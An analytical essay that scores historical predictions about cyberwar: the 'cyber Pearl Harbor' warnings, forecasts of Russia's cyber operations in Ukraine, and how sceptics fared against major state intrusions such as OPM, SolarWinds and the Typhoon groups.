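The clearest cases of hackers cutting off electricity are two blackouts in Ukraine, in December 2015 and December 2016. Power returned within hours both times. In the United States, the nearest case is probably the ransomware attack of May 2021 that shut the Colonial Pipeline and disrupted fuel supplies. According to Rivero's *Stop waiting for a "cyber Pearl Harbor"*, the lead article in the Cyber Defense Review, an Army journal, argued that this was "Cybersecurity's Pearl Harbor Moment". But the attack met none of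 Panetta's three conditions, because it caused no physical destruction and no known deaths, and it inconvenienced the country rather than paralysing it.

Some people think nothing worse has happened because states that could have attacked the United States feared retaliation. Jay Healey argued that deterrence in cyberspace had already existed for about two decades, according to Federal News Network's *Jay Healey, Director of Cyber Statecraft Initiative, Atlantic Council* (2014). If so, Panetta still overestimated the danger, because the deterrent already existed when he gave his warning. He told the same audience that the United States could find its attackers and hold them accountable.

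Researchers can only partly test whether deterrence has prevented a catastrophic cyberattack. Panetta warned about extremist groups as well as states, and such groups have no power grid or banking system against which the United States could retaliate. If fear of retaliation were the only thing preventing an attack, these groups should have struck by now. No terrorist group has carried out a major cyberattack, so they more likely lack the skill. For states, the best evidence would be a document showing that a government had a workable plan and dropped it for fear of the response. Without such documents, outsiders can't tell whether states were afraid to launch an attack or found it too difficult.

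### Whether a country would be paralysed

In 2011, Lawson assumed for the sake of argument that hackers could bring down critical infrastructure, and asked whether society would then collapse as in the scenarios. He based his answer on the history of bombing, blackouts and other disasters.

In the 1920s, military theorists thought that industrial societies were so interdependent that bombing would quickly bring chaos and paralysis. In the Second World War, cities were bombed on an enormous scale and suffered terribly, but they kept working. Britain, Germany and Italy even increased their electricity generation. In Hiroshima, banks began making payments within a day of the atomic bombing, and trams were running on some lines the day after.

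Blackouts are closer to what hackers might cause. In August 2003 an accidental power failure affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada for two days. It cost between $4 billion and $10 billion and, by one count, caused as many as eleven deaths. A sociologist who went out into New York during the blackout found no panic and no rise in crime. Residents directed traffic when the lights failed. On 11 September 2001 nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in an evacuation they largely organised themselves.

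This is good evidence against the panic and social collapse that many scenarios include, but weaker evidence against death and destruction, since bombing caused a great deal of both without making people give up. A two-day summer blackout also doesn't show how a country would cope with several weeks without power in winter. People in wartime cities endured worse for longer, but they had some time to prepare and an obvious enemy to unite against.

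If, as Lawson argues, even the 2003 blackout did not paralyse the nation, then a hacker who caused an identical one would not have fulfilled Panetta's prediction. A sceptic who rejects predictions of national paralysis will therefore almost always be right, even without knowing much about computers. A fairer test would set a lower threshold, such as a cyberattack that cuts off power to a million Americans for a day. No known attack did that in the ten years after Panetta's speech, so the warning fails this test too.

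### Calling espionage a Pearl Harbor

Lawson returned to the subject with Michael Middleton, a scholar of argument at the same university. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), they used rhetorical analysis and content analysis (systematically sorting texts by what they say) to trace the analogy from 1991 to just before the Russian operations of 2016. They found that the phrase had largely kept the same meaning for 25 years, referring to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure with catastrophic physical effects. Government officials did the most to spread the fear, and news media repeated their claims uncritically. The claims often lacked evidence and were unclear about who would attack. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), they recommended abandoning the phrase.

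They studied language rather than accuracy, but the stable meaning is useful to a scorer because people like Hamre and Weldon, who gave no threshold, probably had something like Panetta's in mind. Straub disagrees that the meaning was so stable, and quotes writers who used "Pearl Harbor" for complacency or for infrastructure left undefended. He therefore splits the analogy into the attacker's goal, the event and its impact, and allows a comparison with Pearl Harbor when only one of them fits. An attack that destroyed nothing could then count if it alerted the public to the need for action. This may help people explain an incident, but it also makes it much easier to claim after the fact that a warning came true.

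In December 2020, just after the SolarWinds intrusions into American government agencies came to light, one website announced that the United States had been "hit with 'Cyber-Pearl Harbor'". Senator Richard Durbin called the hack "virtually a declaration of war". Jim Geraghty of National Review recalled that many people had also used the phrase "Cyber-Pearl Harbor" for the Chinese theft of files from the Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015. A few days earlier Sidney Powell, a lawyer who had worked for President Trump, had applied it to an attack on voting machines that never took place.

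Lawson and Valeriano (2020), in *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't*, replied that neither breach came anywhere near the death and destruction that the phrase implies. They wrote that such an event "would be tough to miss". Panetta's 2012 speech supports them. He listed the theft of national security secrets among the threats that "exist today" before moving on to "the even greater danger". Since he described espionage as an existing threat, a later case of it cannot be the catastrophe he predicted.

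SolarWinds should be recorded separately from the predicted "cyber Pearl Harbor" because it was a large, unnoticed theft of information, not a disruptive attack. The people who relabelled it as a Pearl Harbor did have a point, since the 1941 attack was also a failure of intelligence, and Lawson and Valeriano themselves took that to be one of its real lessons. But counting SolarWinds as the predicted attack would turn a false alarm about disruption into a correct prediction. It would also credit the wrong warning, because people had worried about espionage separately for decades. According to Lawson, foreign spying through computer networks was already the main cybersecurity concern of the 1980s.

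Amit Yoran, a former head of cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security, had made a similar claim by 2009, saying that a "cyber-9/11" had already happened, "but it's happened slowly so we don't see it". One of his examples was the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, which the speaker of the Estonian parliament compared to a nuclear explosion. A scientist at the NATO cyber defence centre in Tallinn later described their immediate effects as "minimal" or "nonexistent".

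### The verdicts

If the statements are taken literally, only Panetta's answer to Graham can be marked wrong, because the other speakers gave no deadline and many said only that an attack could happen. The table therefore also scores each statement as a forecast that the event would probably occur, once with a five-year deadline and once with a ten-year deadline. Where a speaker gave no threshold, the table uses the one from Panetta's October 2012 speech.

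| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Threshold | Verdict if meant as a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toffler, 1994 | Attackers can shut down the whole banking system | None | Clear | False alarm |
| Gove, 1995 | "We are facing" an electronic Pearl Harbor | None | None | False alarm |
| Defense Science Board task force, 1997 | The country may one day face one | None | None | False alarm |
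| Smith, 1998 | A nationwide collapse is "not likely" | None | Clear | Correct rejection |
| Hamre, 1999 | It is a credible threat | None | None | False alarm |
| Weldon, 1999 | It is "a matter of when" | None | None | False alarm |
| Clarke and Knake, 2010 | An attack wrecks infrastructure in fifteen minutes and kills thousands | None | Clear | False alarm |
| Panetta, June 2011 | The next Pearl Harbor "could very well be" a cyberattack | None | Fairly clear | False alarm |
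| Panetta, June 2012 | There is a "high risk" of a major attack | June 2017, set by Graham | Clear | False alarm |
| Panetta, October 2012 | Attacks could kill, destroy and paralyse the nation | None | Clear | False alarm |
| Panetta, October 2013 | The prospect is very high unless industry and government cooperate | None | Fairly clear | False alarm, or void if they did cooperate |

The verdicts are the same whether we use five years or ten. The assumption that the speakers meant to forecast something probable matters much more. It is harsh on Hamre and the task force, who may have meant only that the danger deserved attention, and on Clarke and Knake, who were telling a story. Excluding those three warnings still leaves seven false alarms.

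Four of the seven warnings are Panetta's, though, and he was repeating himself. Counting his as one leaves four warnings from four speakers, all wrong about roughly the same event. The list also consists of statements that people still quote, so it shows that the famous warnings failed but not how often security officials in general are wrong.

### A rare event may still come

The remaining defence is that a catastrophe can be a real danger and still not happen for decades. Lawson found the same reasoning among the bombing theorists. New York had several blackouts in the 1930s without serious disorder, and the theorists replied that a deliberate attack would be different. They also argued that infrastructure could be fragile even though it had never failed. Their logic was sound but their prediction was wrong, and the fear of German bombing it encouraged was one reason Britain did not act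 against Hitler sooner.

If the chance of a cyber Pearl Harbor had been 2 percent in every year since 1991, the chance of getting through 35 years without one would be 49 percent (0.98 multiplied by itself 35 times). At 10 percent a year, it would be only 2.5 percent. The record is therefore compatible with a small yearly risk but hard to reconcile with a large one. This helps defend people who said such an attack was possible, but does little to defend those who said or implied that it was close.

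The calculation assumes the risk stays the same each year, which is doubtful. Far more of the economy depends on computers now than in 1991, and defences have changed too. Panetta repeated his warning in April 2022, in the Association of the U.S. Army's *Panetta Warns of 'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*. The 2022 warning stays open until April 2027 under the five-year deadline and April 2032 under the ten-year one.

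AI gives people a new reason to think the risk has risen, but it has not made the warnings easier to score. CIA director Ratcliffe, for example, compared frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons" without specifying an attack, a date or an amount of damage. His statement can't be scored as a forecast even under the generous rule used for Gove and Weldon, because it doesn't predict an event. A version that could be scored might give a 5 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, a cyberattack using AI will cut off power to a million Americans for at least a day.

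## Scoring predictions about Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine

In late 2021, as Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border, analysts argued about what its hackers would do if it invaded. The invasion on 24 February 2022 tested their predictions within weeks. Some experts had predicted a cyber "shock and awe" and many had predicted the opposite, though many people remember only the first prediction, which failed. Russia launched an extraordinary number of destructive cyberattacks, but they did little for its army.

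The predictions are better scored on five separate points, because a single verdict would hide the mix of results. The points are how many attacks Russia would launch, how much they would destroy, whether they would help its army, whether they would spread to other countries, and how much Russia would gain from spying.

### Predictions from before the invasion

In December 2021, William Courtney and Peter Wilson of RAND published *Expect 'shock and awe' if Russia invades Ukraine* in The Hill. They thought Russia would probably use "massive cyber and electronic warfare tools" and long-range precision missiles in the hope that Ukraine's defences or its will to fight would collapse. (Electronic warfare includes jamming radio and satellite signals.) They did not predict that this would work. They compared Russia's hope to the wishful thinking of the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and the United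 States in Iraq, and wrote that Russia could suffer badly if Ukraine held out.

Jason Healey, who had earlier credited deterrence with preventing a major cyberattack, made a more specific prediction in *Preparing for Inevitable Cyber Surprise* (Healey, 2022). He wrote on 12 January that if Russia attacked, "the opening salvo is likely to be with offensive cyber capabilities". He argued that past restraint might be a poor guide, because states had held back during the fairly peaceful decades since the Cold War but might take extreme risks in a land war in Europe. In one of his scenarios, Russia used an intrusion like SolarWinds to wipe data at thousands of organisations and frightened Washington into backing down.

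Other warnings were broader. In late January, Miller's Politico article *Russian Invasion of Ukraine Could Redefine Cyber Warfare* (2022) collected experts' worst-case scenarios. RANE's *In Ukraine, a Massive Hack Fuels Fears of Russian Cyberattacks* (2022) predicted that cyberattacks would remain "a critical component" of Russia's campaign. A week before the invasion, The Dispatch's *The U.S. Must Prepare to Withstand a Cyberattack* (2022) focused on attacks on America. The invasion contradicted some analysts' suggestion that Russia might not need to invade because it could achieve much the same effect by hacking from across the border.

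The main prediction on the other side came from the scholars Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk, whose article *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'* appeared in War on the Rocks in February 2022, shortly before the invasion. They predicted that Russia would rely mainly on military force and that cyber operations would bring "at best" marginal gains. They called the chance of a cyber strike that could replace an invasion "vanishingly small". They thought hacking in support of the army was more likely, but expected it to bring mainly tactical advantages, most probably by disrupting communications or helping to find targets. They considered the main cyber threat to be malware spreading accidentally beyond Ukraine, as NotPetya had.

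Their evidence came from Russia's previous eight years of hacking in Ukraine. One of them had run statistical tests on thousands of cyber and military operations from 2014 to 2016 and found no significant correlation between the two. The other had studied five large operations against Ukraine, including the two blackouts, and found that only NotPetya did measurable strategic harm, costing the country about half a percent of its annual output. They asked why the same hackers, with the same skills and kinds of targets, should now do much better, and why Russia had paid to mobilise an army if hacking was so effective. But they were less careful with their opponents' claims. Their summary of Courtney and Wilson leaves out the jamming and the missiles, which makes the RAND prediction sound like one about hacking alone.

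Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, belongs mostly with the sceptics. He thought an invasion was almost certain but told people not to "overplay the importance of cyber in this conflict", according to The Record's *Why this threat intelligence expert believes cyberattacks aren't Ukraine's biggest concern*.

A cutoff at 24 February removes some of the most quoted statements. Healey's remark that Russia would be the first capable state to "put it all on the line" appeared that day, after the invasion had begun, in *What does 21st-century cyber warfare look like?* (2022), an edition of the Washington Post newsletter The Cybersecurity 202. Axios' *Top senator warns Putin cyberattacks could trigger bigger war* (2022), which reported officials' fears of paralysed communications, has the same date. Among the sceptics, the cutoff excludes Lonergan, Lonergan and colleagues, who wrote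 on 7 March in *Putin's invasion of Ukraine didn't rely on cyberwarfare* (2022) that the lack of a decisive cyber campaign had not surprised them. Before the invasion, two of the four had argued in Good Authority's *What do Russia's cyber moves mean for the Ukraine crisis?* that Russia's hacking might be preparation for war or an alternative to it, and that nobody could tell which. That was a sensible answer to a different question, so they can't be credited with a prediction.

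Most researchers may well have been sceptics. The Washington Post newsletter reported that many of them were "betting on a smaller role" for hacking. A day later Beecroft (2022), in *Ukraine's Allies Need a Better Framework to Assess Cyber Threats*, wrote that most expert commentary had played down the fear of decisive cyberattacks. He thought scholars tended to describe the most likely course of events, while journalists and security analysts described the most dangerous one. If he was right, some of the apparent disagreement came from people answering different questions, and it would be unfair to score a worst case as if its author had thought it probable.

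### What Russia's hackers did

An hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers from Russian military intelligence attacked a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They flooded the network with traffic, which made it hard for many modems to stay online. Meanwhile, they broke into the part of the network that its operators use to manage customers' equipment and sent commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. Some were still offline more than two weeks later, and Viasat had to ship tens of thousands of replacement modems.

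The most detailed account of these operations is *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, 2022), a Carnegie Endowment study that covers roughly the first nine months of the war. Besides the attack on Viasat, it describes attacks on two Ukrainian internet providers, Triolan and Ukrtelecom. Triolan was attacked at the same time as Viasat and again on 9 March, and each attack disrupted service for perhaps a day or two. Later in March, Ukrtelecom lost 85 percent of its connectivity, partly because it cut off most customers itself to protect the military's service. Most of the connectivity was back the next day.

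Russia also used wipers, malware that deletes data so that the victim's computers stop working. By late June, Microsoft had detected eight kinds of destructive malware used against 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies. The security firm Talos listed only eight important wiper incidents worldwide between 2012 and 2018. That list is incomplete, but Bateman thinks it is about the right size, and he suggests Russia's campaign may have been the largest series of separate destructive cyberattacks ever conducted.

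Russia's destructive attacks soon became less frequent. Microsoft counted 22 organisations facing destructive attacks in the first week of the war, about three attacks a week over the next five weeks, and about one a week from mid-April to late June. It saw almost none in August and September and a small rise in October. Mandiant, another security company, had lower numbers because it counted attacks instead of victims, but it also found a steep fall, from five attacks in the first week to one between June and September. Russia also introduced new kinds of malware less often. Microsoft counted four in the first week and none between early April and late June.

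Cyberattacks on the power grid failed. On 8 April the unit behind the 2016 blackout tried to cut power in one Ukrainian region with an improved version of its old malware. A Ukrainian official said the hackers had hoped to leave 1.5 to 2 million people without electricity. Ukraine's emergency response team and the Slovak security firm ESET stopped the attack while it was under way. In July the energy company DTEK reported a second failed attack.

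Bateman's study ends too early to include the largest cyber disruption of the later war. In December 2023 hackers knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers, and it took days to restore full service. An attack of that size in February 2022 would have closely resembled what the alarmists had feared, but this one came 22 months later, too late to support the start of the invasion.

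### How Bateman judged the military effect

Bateman looked at what the attacks achieved, since outsiders can rarely know what the attackers intended. He assumed that Russia had carried out many undiscovered operations, but that these were not vastly more effective than the known ones. He also checked the battlefield for signs of hidden successes. For example, if hackers had been giving Russian gunners the live positions of Ukrainian units, the pattern of artillery fire might show it. Because companies and governments had reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet, he trusted their reports of particular intrusions more than their claims about what the intrusions meant.

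Bateman then compared cyberattacks with conventional attacks on the same kinds of targets. In the first four months of the war, Russia damaged about 50 organisations with destructive malware and carried out 3,654 missile strikes. By 1 May, cyberattacks had caused 5 substantial disruptions at telecoms providers, while physical strikes and war-related financial problems had caused 21. Hackers had caused no known blackouts by early November, but missiles had caused many, and that month President Zelenskyy said that 4.5 million Ukrainians were without power. These ratios can't measure relative importance exactly, because a missile strike and a deleted database are different things. But Bateman found no cyberattack, except possibly the one on Viasat, with a military effect large enough to make up for the difference in numbers.

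The Viasat attack is the hardest case to score. The Ukrainian official Victor Zhora at first described "a really huge loss in communications", but later said that the army's landlines had kept working and that it had used Viasat only as a backup. Ukrainian commanders near Kyiv did lose contact with their soldiers, but they blamed jamming. Bateman points out that troops in battle may not have been able to tell jamming from hacking, and that losing a backup matters more when the main system is failing. He concludes that the attack plausibly helped Russia in the first days of the invasion. Alperovitch, who had warned against overplaying cyber, called it "perhaps the most strategically impactful cyber operation in wartime history". Bateman notes that this is a fairly low bar, because states have carried out very few disruptive cyber operations in wartime.

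Microsoft argued that Russia had also coordinated its hacking with its troops and missiles later in the war. Part of its evidence was a comparison of malicious network activity and fighting across 24 Ukrainian provinces. The two matched in 15 provinces, where both were high or both were low, and differed in 9. If a match were as likely as a mismatch, 15 or more provinces would match by chance about 15 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of coordination.

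A better example comes from the city of Dnipro, where a destructive cyberattack targeted a government agency on 11 March, the day of the first major Russian strikes on the city. Bateman imagined the best outcome for Russia at each level of the war. The malware might have permanently deleted the agency's data, and this might have slowed the emergency services enough to contribute to the one death from the strikes. But the attack was probably meant to prepare for a siege that Russia never had the forces to attempt, so it had no strategic value even on these generous assumptions.

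Spying was harder to judge. Ukraine's cybersecurity agency counted 242 information-gathering operations in the first four months and 56 that disrupted or destroyed systems. Another 498 fell into categories, such as "intrusion attempt", that did not show their purpose. Even if none of these were espionage, more than a third would have to have been disruptive for disruption to outnumber spying. Spying was therefore probably more common, but Bateman found little sign that it helped. Field research showed Russian gunners relying on drones, radar and other familiar methods to find their targets. Hackers entered a government network in Vinnytsia two days before missiles hit the city's airport, but Russia could have located the control towers without hacking. Russian leaders also badly misjudged Ukraine's willingness to fight, despite years of access to information about the country.

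### Why the attacks achieved so little

Early in the war, Lawfare published a sceptical analysis noting how little effort Russia had made to strike the core of Ukraine's internet. The timing of Russia's cyberattacks counts against one explanation, that it expected a short war and wanted to take over a working country. Wipers were most numerous in those early weeks, when Russia had the most reason to preserve infrastructure. Once it had given up on a quick victory and was bombing power stations, it no longer had that reason to hold back, yet its cyberattacks never returned to the level of the first week.

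Russia's hope of a short war may have done more harm by leading to bad planning. Brookings' *White House warns of possible Russian cyberattack* noted that Russia's armed forces struggled even to coordinate aircraft with ground troops, so it was no surprise if they failed to fit hacking into an unrealistic plan. Bad planning helps explain why the attacks helped the army so little, but not why they became less frequent as the war went on. At least the opening attacks were also well timed.

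Another possible explanation for Russia's choice of targets is doctrine. In *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, Wilde argues that Russia had long aimed its cyberattacks mainly at civilian infrastructure rather than the military, to demoralise Ukraine's leaders and people. He thinks the attacks rallied Ukrainians instead. There is no publicly known case of Russian hackers disabling Ukrainian military equipment in the field, which fits his argument. But much of that equipment dated from Soviet times and probably had little or no network connection, so the hackers might have failed even with a different doctrine. The attack on Viasat also shows that they would attack a military target when they could reach one.

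The difficulty of preparing attacks is the explanation that best fits the fall in tempo. Lonergan and colleagues explain that shutting down a command or air-defence system takes years of investment and access gained in advance. Russia could use its stock of prepared malware and access in the first week, but then had to replace both during a war. That would produce an initial burst of attacks, then fewer and cruder ones, which is what Microsoft and Mandiant saw. By October, Zhora was describing Russian hacking as "opportunistic behavior". But Russia kept up or even increased its hacking in other countries, so it could probably have assigned more hackers to Ukraine if it had made this a priority.

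Russia also had less need for cyberattacks because it could use conventional weapons. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) distinguishes cyber operations that replace military force from those that support it. Stuxnet replaced force by damaging Iran's nuclear programme without an air strike. Much of the advantage of replacing force disappears when a country is already at war. Russia no longer had to hide its involvement, and its missiles could reach any part of Ukraine.

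### Whether the defenders made the prediction false

Ukraine's experience is the best evidence so far that a cyber prediction can fail because defenders prepared. Ukraine's defenders blocked specific attacks, including one on the power grid in April 2022. *Cyber War and Ukraine*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls better-than-expected defences the primary reason Russia's efforts had so little effect. American and British teams had arrived in December 2021, and companies such as Microsoft helped find and remove intruders.

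The warnings deserve part of the credit, since the foreign teams came because their governments expected attacks. But CSIS also thinks Ukraine was better prepared because Russia had been attacking it since 2014. Ukraine learned from blackouts and NotPetya, and would presumably have improved its defences even if nobody in Washington had predicted shock and awe. Nobody can say exactly how much the warnings and Ukraine's own experience each contributed.

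Stopping attacks does not fully explain why Russia's cyber operations had limited effect, because many attacks got through. Microsoft said that Russia permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems in dozens of Ukrainian organisations, although the head of Ukraine's cybersecurity agency claimed that no attack had destroyed any databases. Microsoft still found only "limited operational impact" on the victims. Backups, spare connections and quick repairs, which also count as defence, probably helped. For example, Starlink satellite terminals began to reach Ukraine four days after the attack on Viasat.

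Without the defenders, the April attempt on the grid might have cut power to well over a million people, and the malware's designers had tried to make restoration difficult. The defenders may therefore have prevented the most destructive cyberattack of 2022. But their success can hardly explain why Ukraine did not collapse, because Russian missiles repeatedly caused larger blackouts later that year and Ukraine kept fighting. It would probably have survived the same harm from hackers. Bateman reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He considers the defence exceptional, but lists so many other obstacles that removing several of them might still not have made Russia's cyber operations much more useful.

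The defenders' success also may not carry over to other countries. Ariel Levite warns in a study for the Carnegie Endowment that other countries may not have as much foreign help as Ukraine, or specialists as experienced. Accounts of the success may also be exaggerated, since both Ukraine and the companies that helped it benefit from describing the defence as a triumph.

### The argument that people overlooked the cyberwar

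David Cattler and Daniel Black, two NATO intelligence officials, argued in April 2022 that the cyberwar had happened and analysts had missed it. They thought people were looking at each attack separately and overlooking the scale of the campaign amid the conventional violence. On 24 February alone, they wrote, Russia successfully deployed more destructive malware than the rest of the world's cyber powers usually do in a year. They called cyber operations Russia's "biggest military success to date" in the war. They also considered it unfair to judge cyber operations by whether they produced shock and awe, because no branch of warfare decides a war alone.

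They were right about the scale, and Bateman's figures support them. Their claim of military success is weaker. They made it in April, when most of the evidence came from the first weeks of the war and the later lull was only beginning to show. The claim also depends on counting malware, which measures Russia's effort rather than its military results. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, which CSIS published during the war's second year, replied in effect that the expected "thunder run" never materialised and that Russia had not launched an all-out cyberwar against Ukraine or its Western backers. It attributed this to Ukrainian determination, the nature of cyber operations and Russia's preference for spreading misinformation.

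The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Bateman compares Cattler and Black's remark that no branch decides a war alone with the sceptic Ciaran Martin's view that cyber might influence the war at the margins but would not decide it, which is almost the same opinion. The argument continued partly because nobody had agreed on what would count as success. As late as November 2023, CNA's *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* still quoted descriptions ranging from the "world's first full-scale cyberwar" to attacks that had "fallen flat".

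More recent opinion favours the sceptics. The Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) found that Russia did not deliver the expected "kill strike", that Ukrainian and NATO defences mostly held, and that Moscow was seriously incompetent at coordinating hacking with the fighting. However, it measures the defences against the severe attacks people expected in early 2022, so Ukraine could have held up better than feared and still have suffered a great deal of damage.

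### The verdicts on the five points

The forecasters gave no thresholds, so the table supplies them. The first deadline is the end of 2022, because most of the predictions were about the invasion itself, and the second is the end of 2023.

| | What would count as a yes | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | More destructive attacks than in any known earlier campaign | About 50 organisations hit in four months | Yes |
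| Destruction | A cyberattack leaves a million people without power, phone or internet for more than a day | No known case in 2022, then Kyivstar in December 2023 | No by the first deadline, yes by the second |
| Military effect | Cyberattacks clearly change the course of a campaign | Viasat may have helped Russia for a few days | No |
| Spillover | Damage abroad on the scale of NotPetya, or a crippling attack on a Western country | Tens of thousands of Viasat customers offline | No |
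| Intelligence gathering | Spying clearly improves Russia's decisions or targeting | Much spying, little visible benefit | Probably no, but still open |

The alarmists correctly predicted a large volume of cyberattacks. Healey's prediction about the opening salvo came true almost to the hour, and if "likely" meant 75 percent, its Brier score is 0.06. Courtney and Wilson's prediction also scores well if taken literally, because Russia did combine large numbers of cyberattacks with jamming and missiles. Readers who took "shock and awe" to mean that hackers would make Ukraine collapse turned out to be wrong, but the article never predicted that.

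Maschmeyer and Kostyuk were right about the military effect of cyber operations, the point that mattered most for the war. If "vanishingly small" meant 2 percent, their forecast about a cyber strike replacing an invasion scores 0.0004. They also named disrupting communications as one of the most likely uses of cyber operations, which is close to what happened in the Viasat attack. They did not predict the number of attacks, so it does not count against them, though it would probably have surprised a reader of their article.

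The score for predictions of destruction depends on the deadline, unlike the score for predictions of a cyber Pearl Harbor. If the deadline is the end of 2022, they were a false alarm. Extending it by a year makes them a hit, but the attack that counts came nearly two years into the invasion, and the forecasters had predicted one at the start. The earlier deadline fits what they wrote better.

Both camps overestimated spillover. Maschmeyer and Kostyuk feared another NotPetya, and others feared a deliberate attack on Western infrastructure. Some damage did cross borders, affecting the Viasat customers and, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Must Implement Lessons on "Hybrid" Conflict from Ukraine War*, linked organisations in Lithuania and Latvia. But by December 2022 nobody had detected new malware that spread by itself as NotPetya had. This also counts against Healey's view that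 a state at war would take extreme risks in cyberspace. Russia risked its army and economy on the invasion, but its hackers seem to have been more cautious outside Ukraine.

The verdict on intelligence gathering is the least certain. Alperovitch had listed it among the likely uses of hacking before the war, and the Ukrainian figures support him on its volume. Its usefulness is harder to judge because neither government has much reason to publish the evidence. Bateman could rule out some uses from how Russia used its artillery, but he had no comparable way to find out whether stolen documents had changed a decision in Moscow.

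## Scoring those who underestimated state intrusions

State intrusions count against the cyberwar sceptics who judged Ukraine well only if those sceptics predicted that the intrusions would not happen. Critics often blame them for missing this danger. While scholars were arguing that cyberwar was overrated, foreign spies copied the US government's personnel files, broke into the networks of nine federal agencies through a software update and listened to the phone calls of senior politicians.

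Forecasters who never mentioned an event and forecasters who ruled it out both failed to predict it, but only those who ruled it out made a deflationary prediction that turned out to be wrong. Ruling out one event does not become a mistake when a different one happens.

### What the sceptics predicted

Thomas Rid's 2013 book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* took a strict definition of war from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, under which an act of war must be violent, or at least potentially so, and must be a means to a political end. Rid knew of no cyberattack that met this definition and thought it highly unlikely that one ever would. He sorted political cyberattacks into espionage, sabotage and subversion, and argued that the focus on war distracted people from them. Reason's review, *Cyberwar Is Mostly Bunk*, told readers to expect more of all three. The intrusions therefore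 fit Rid's argument, although he had little risk of being proved wrong by them, because no data theft, however large, could have met his definition of war.

In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, Gartzke (2013) tried to explain why states would hold back. He thought that people who predicted cyberwar focused on what attackers could do and neglected what they would gain. A state that wants to coerce another has to make its threat believable, but with a cyberattack that means revealing something about the weakness it plans to exploit, which the target can then repair. Attacking without warning preserves surprise, but the damage is usually temporary, so the state gains little unless it is ready to follow up with troops or other force. Gartzke concluded that cyberattacks would mostly help states that were already strong.

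This argument gives no reason to expect less spying. Gartzke wrote that espionage works best when nobody knows about the operation, so the secrecy that ruins a threat helps a spy. Discussing the article for Good Authority, Henry Farrell noted that Gartzke accepted that many actors wanted to spy on American networks. The theory also suggests a reason for pre-positioning. If a cyberattack is useful mainly alongside an invasion or a blockade, a strong state considering either would want to have its access ready. Volt Typhoon appears to be preparing such access, which fits Gartzke's theory, though he did not predict it.

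*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2012) questioned the evidence for the warnings, comparing them to the claims made about Iraq before the 2003 invasion and to the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers. Brito and Watkins wanted a better justification for spending more on cybersecurity, and they asked officials to release evidence and to stop treating crime, espionage and war as one threat. A critic replied on the CITP Blog, in *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, that their conclusions were wrong. But the later intrusions cannot refute their request for evidence, because it was not a forecast.

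Jon Lindsay took the greatest risk of the four because he wrote about Chinese espionage itself. In *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), he argued that Americans exaggerated the Chinese threat and that Western cyber capabilities outmatched China's. In the abstract, he accepted that China actively infiltrated foreign targets but called its ability to absorb stolen data "questionable", especially in the most competitive industries, where the United States dominated.

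He reasoned that copying a file is only the first step. Somebody has to find the useful documents in an enormous haul, translate them and pass them to a company that can use them. That company also needs engineers, suppliers and practical experience that the documents do not contain. A thief can fail at any of these steps, so the amount of data stolen is a poor measure of the advantage gained.

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, challenged the article a few months later. In Brenner and Lindsay (2015), *Correspondence*, he summarised Lindsay's view that Chinese cyber operations were "relentlessly irritating" but greatly exaggerated as a threat. "Exaggerated" has no threshold, so a scorer can't mark the claim true or false. But intruders had already copied millions of files from a federal agency unnoticed, and the discovery would surprise anyone whom the article had reassured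 about Chinese espionage.

### How long the intrusions stayed hidden

That agency was the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on US government employees. The intruders took personnel records and the files of people whom the government had investigated for security clearances. The clearance files included details of people's finances, relatives and foreign contacts. American officials blamed China.

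In the SolarWinds campaign, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to network-management software made by a Texas company. Thousands of customers installed the update, and the service then chose which of them to spy on. The security firm FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network.

The other two intrusions were Chinese. Microsoft publicly identified Volt Typhoon, the group that broke into American infrastructure, in May 2023. News of Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into telephone companies, came out in September 2024. Anne Neuberger, then a White House security adviser, said Salt Typhoon had recorded the calls of "very senior" political figures, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*.

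The table shows how long each intrusion went unnoticed and how much the estimate of its scope grew. The OPM dates come from a 2016 investigation by the House Oversight Committee, and the SolarWinds start date comes from the company's timeline. The start dates for the two Typhoon groups come from 2024 and 2025 advisories by US and allied agencies.

| Intrusion | Earliest known start | Discovery | Delay | First public estimate of scope | Latest estimate | Growth |
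|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | May 2014 | April 2015 | 11 months | 4 million people (June 2015) | 22.1 million people (July 2015) | 5.5 times |
| SolarWinds | September 2019 | December 2020 | 15 months | 2 federal agencies (December 2020) | 9 federal agencies (February 2021) | 4.5 times |
| Volt Typhoon | Early 2019 or before | May 2023 | Over 4 years | About two dozen organisations (Washington Post, December 2023) | Hundreds of organisations (a company's count, October 2026) | At least 8 times, but the counts differ in kind |
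| Salt Typhoon | 2021 or before | September 2024 | Nearly 3 years or more | About two dozen countries (White House, December 2024) | Over 80 countries (FBI, 2025) | About 3 times |

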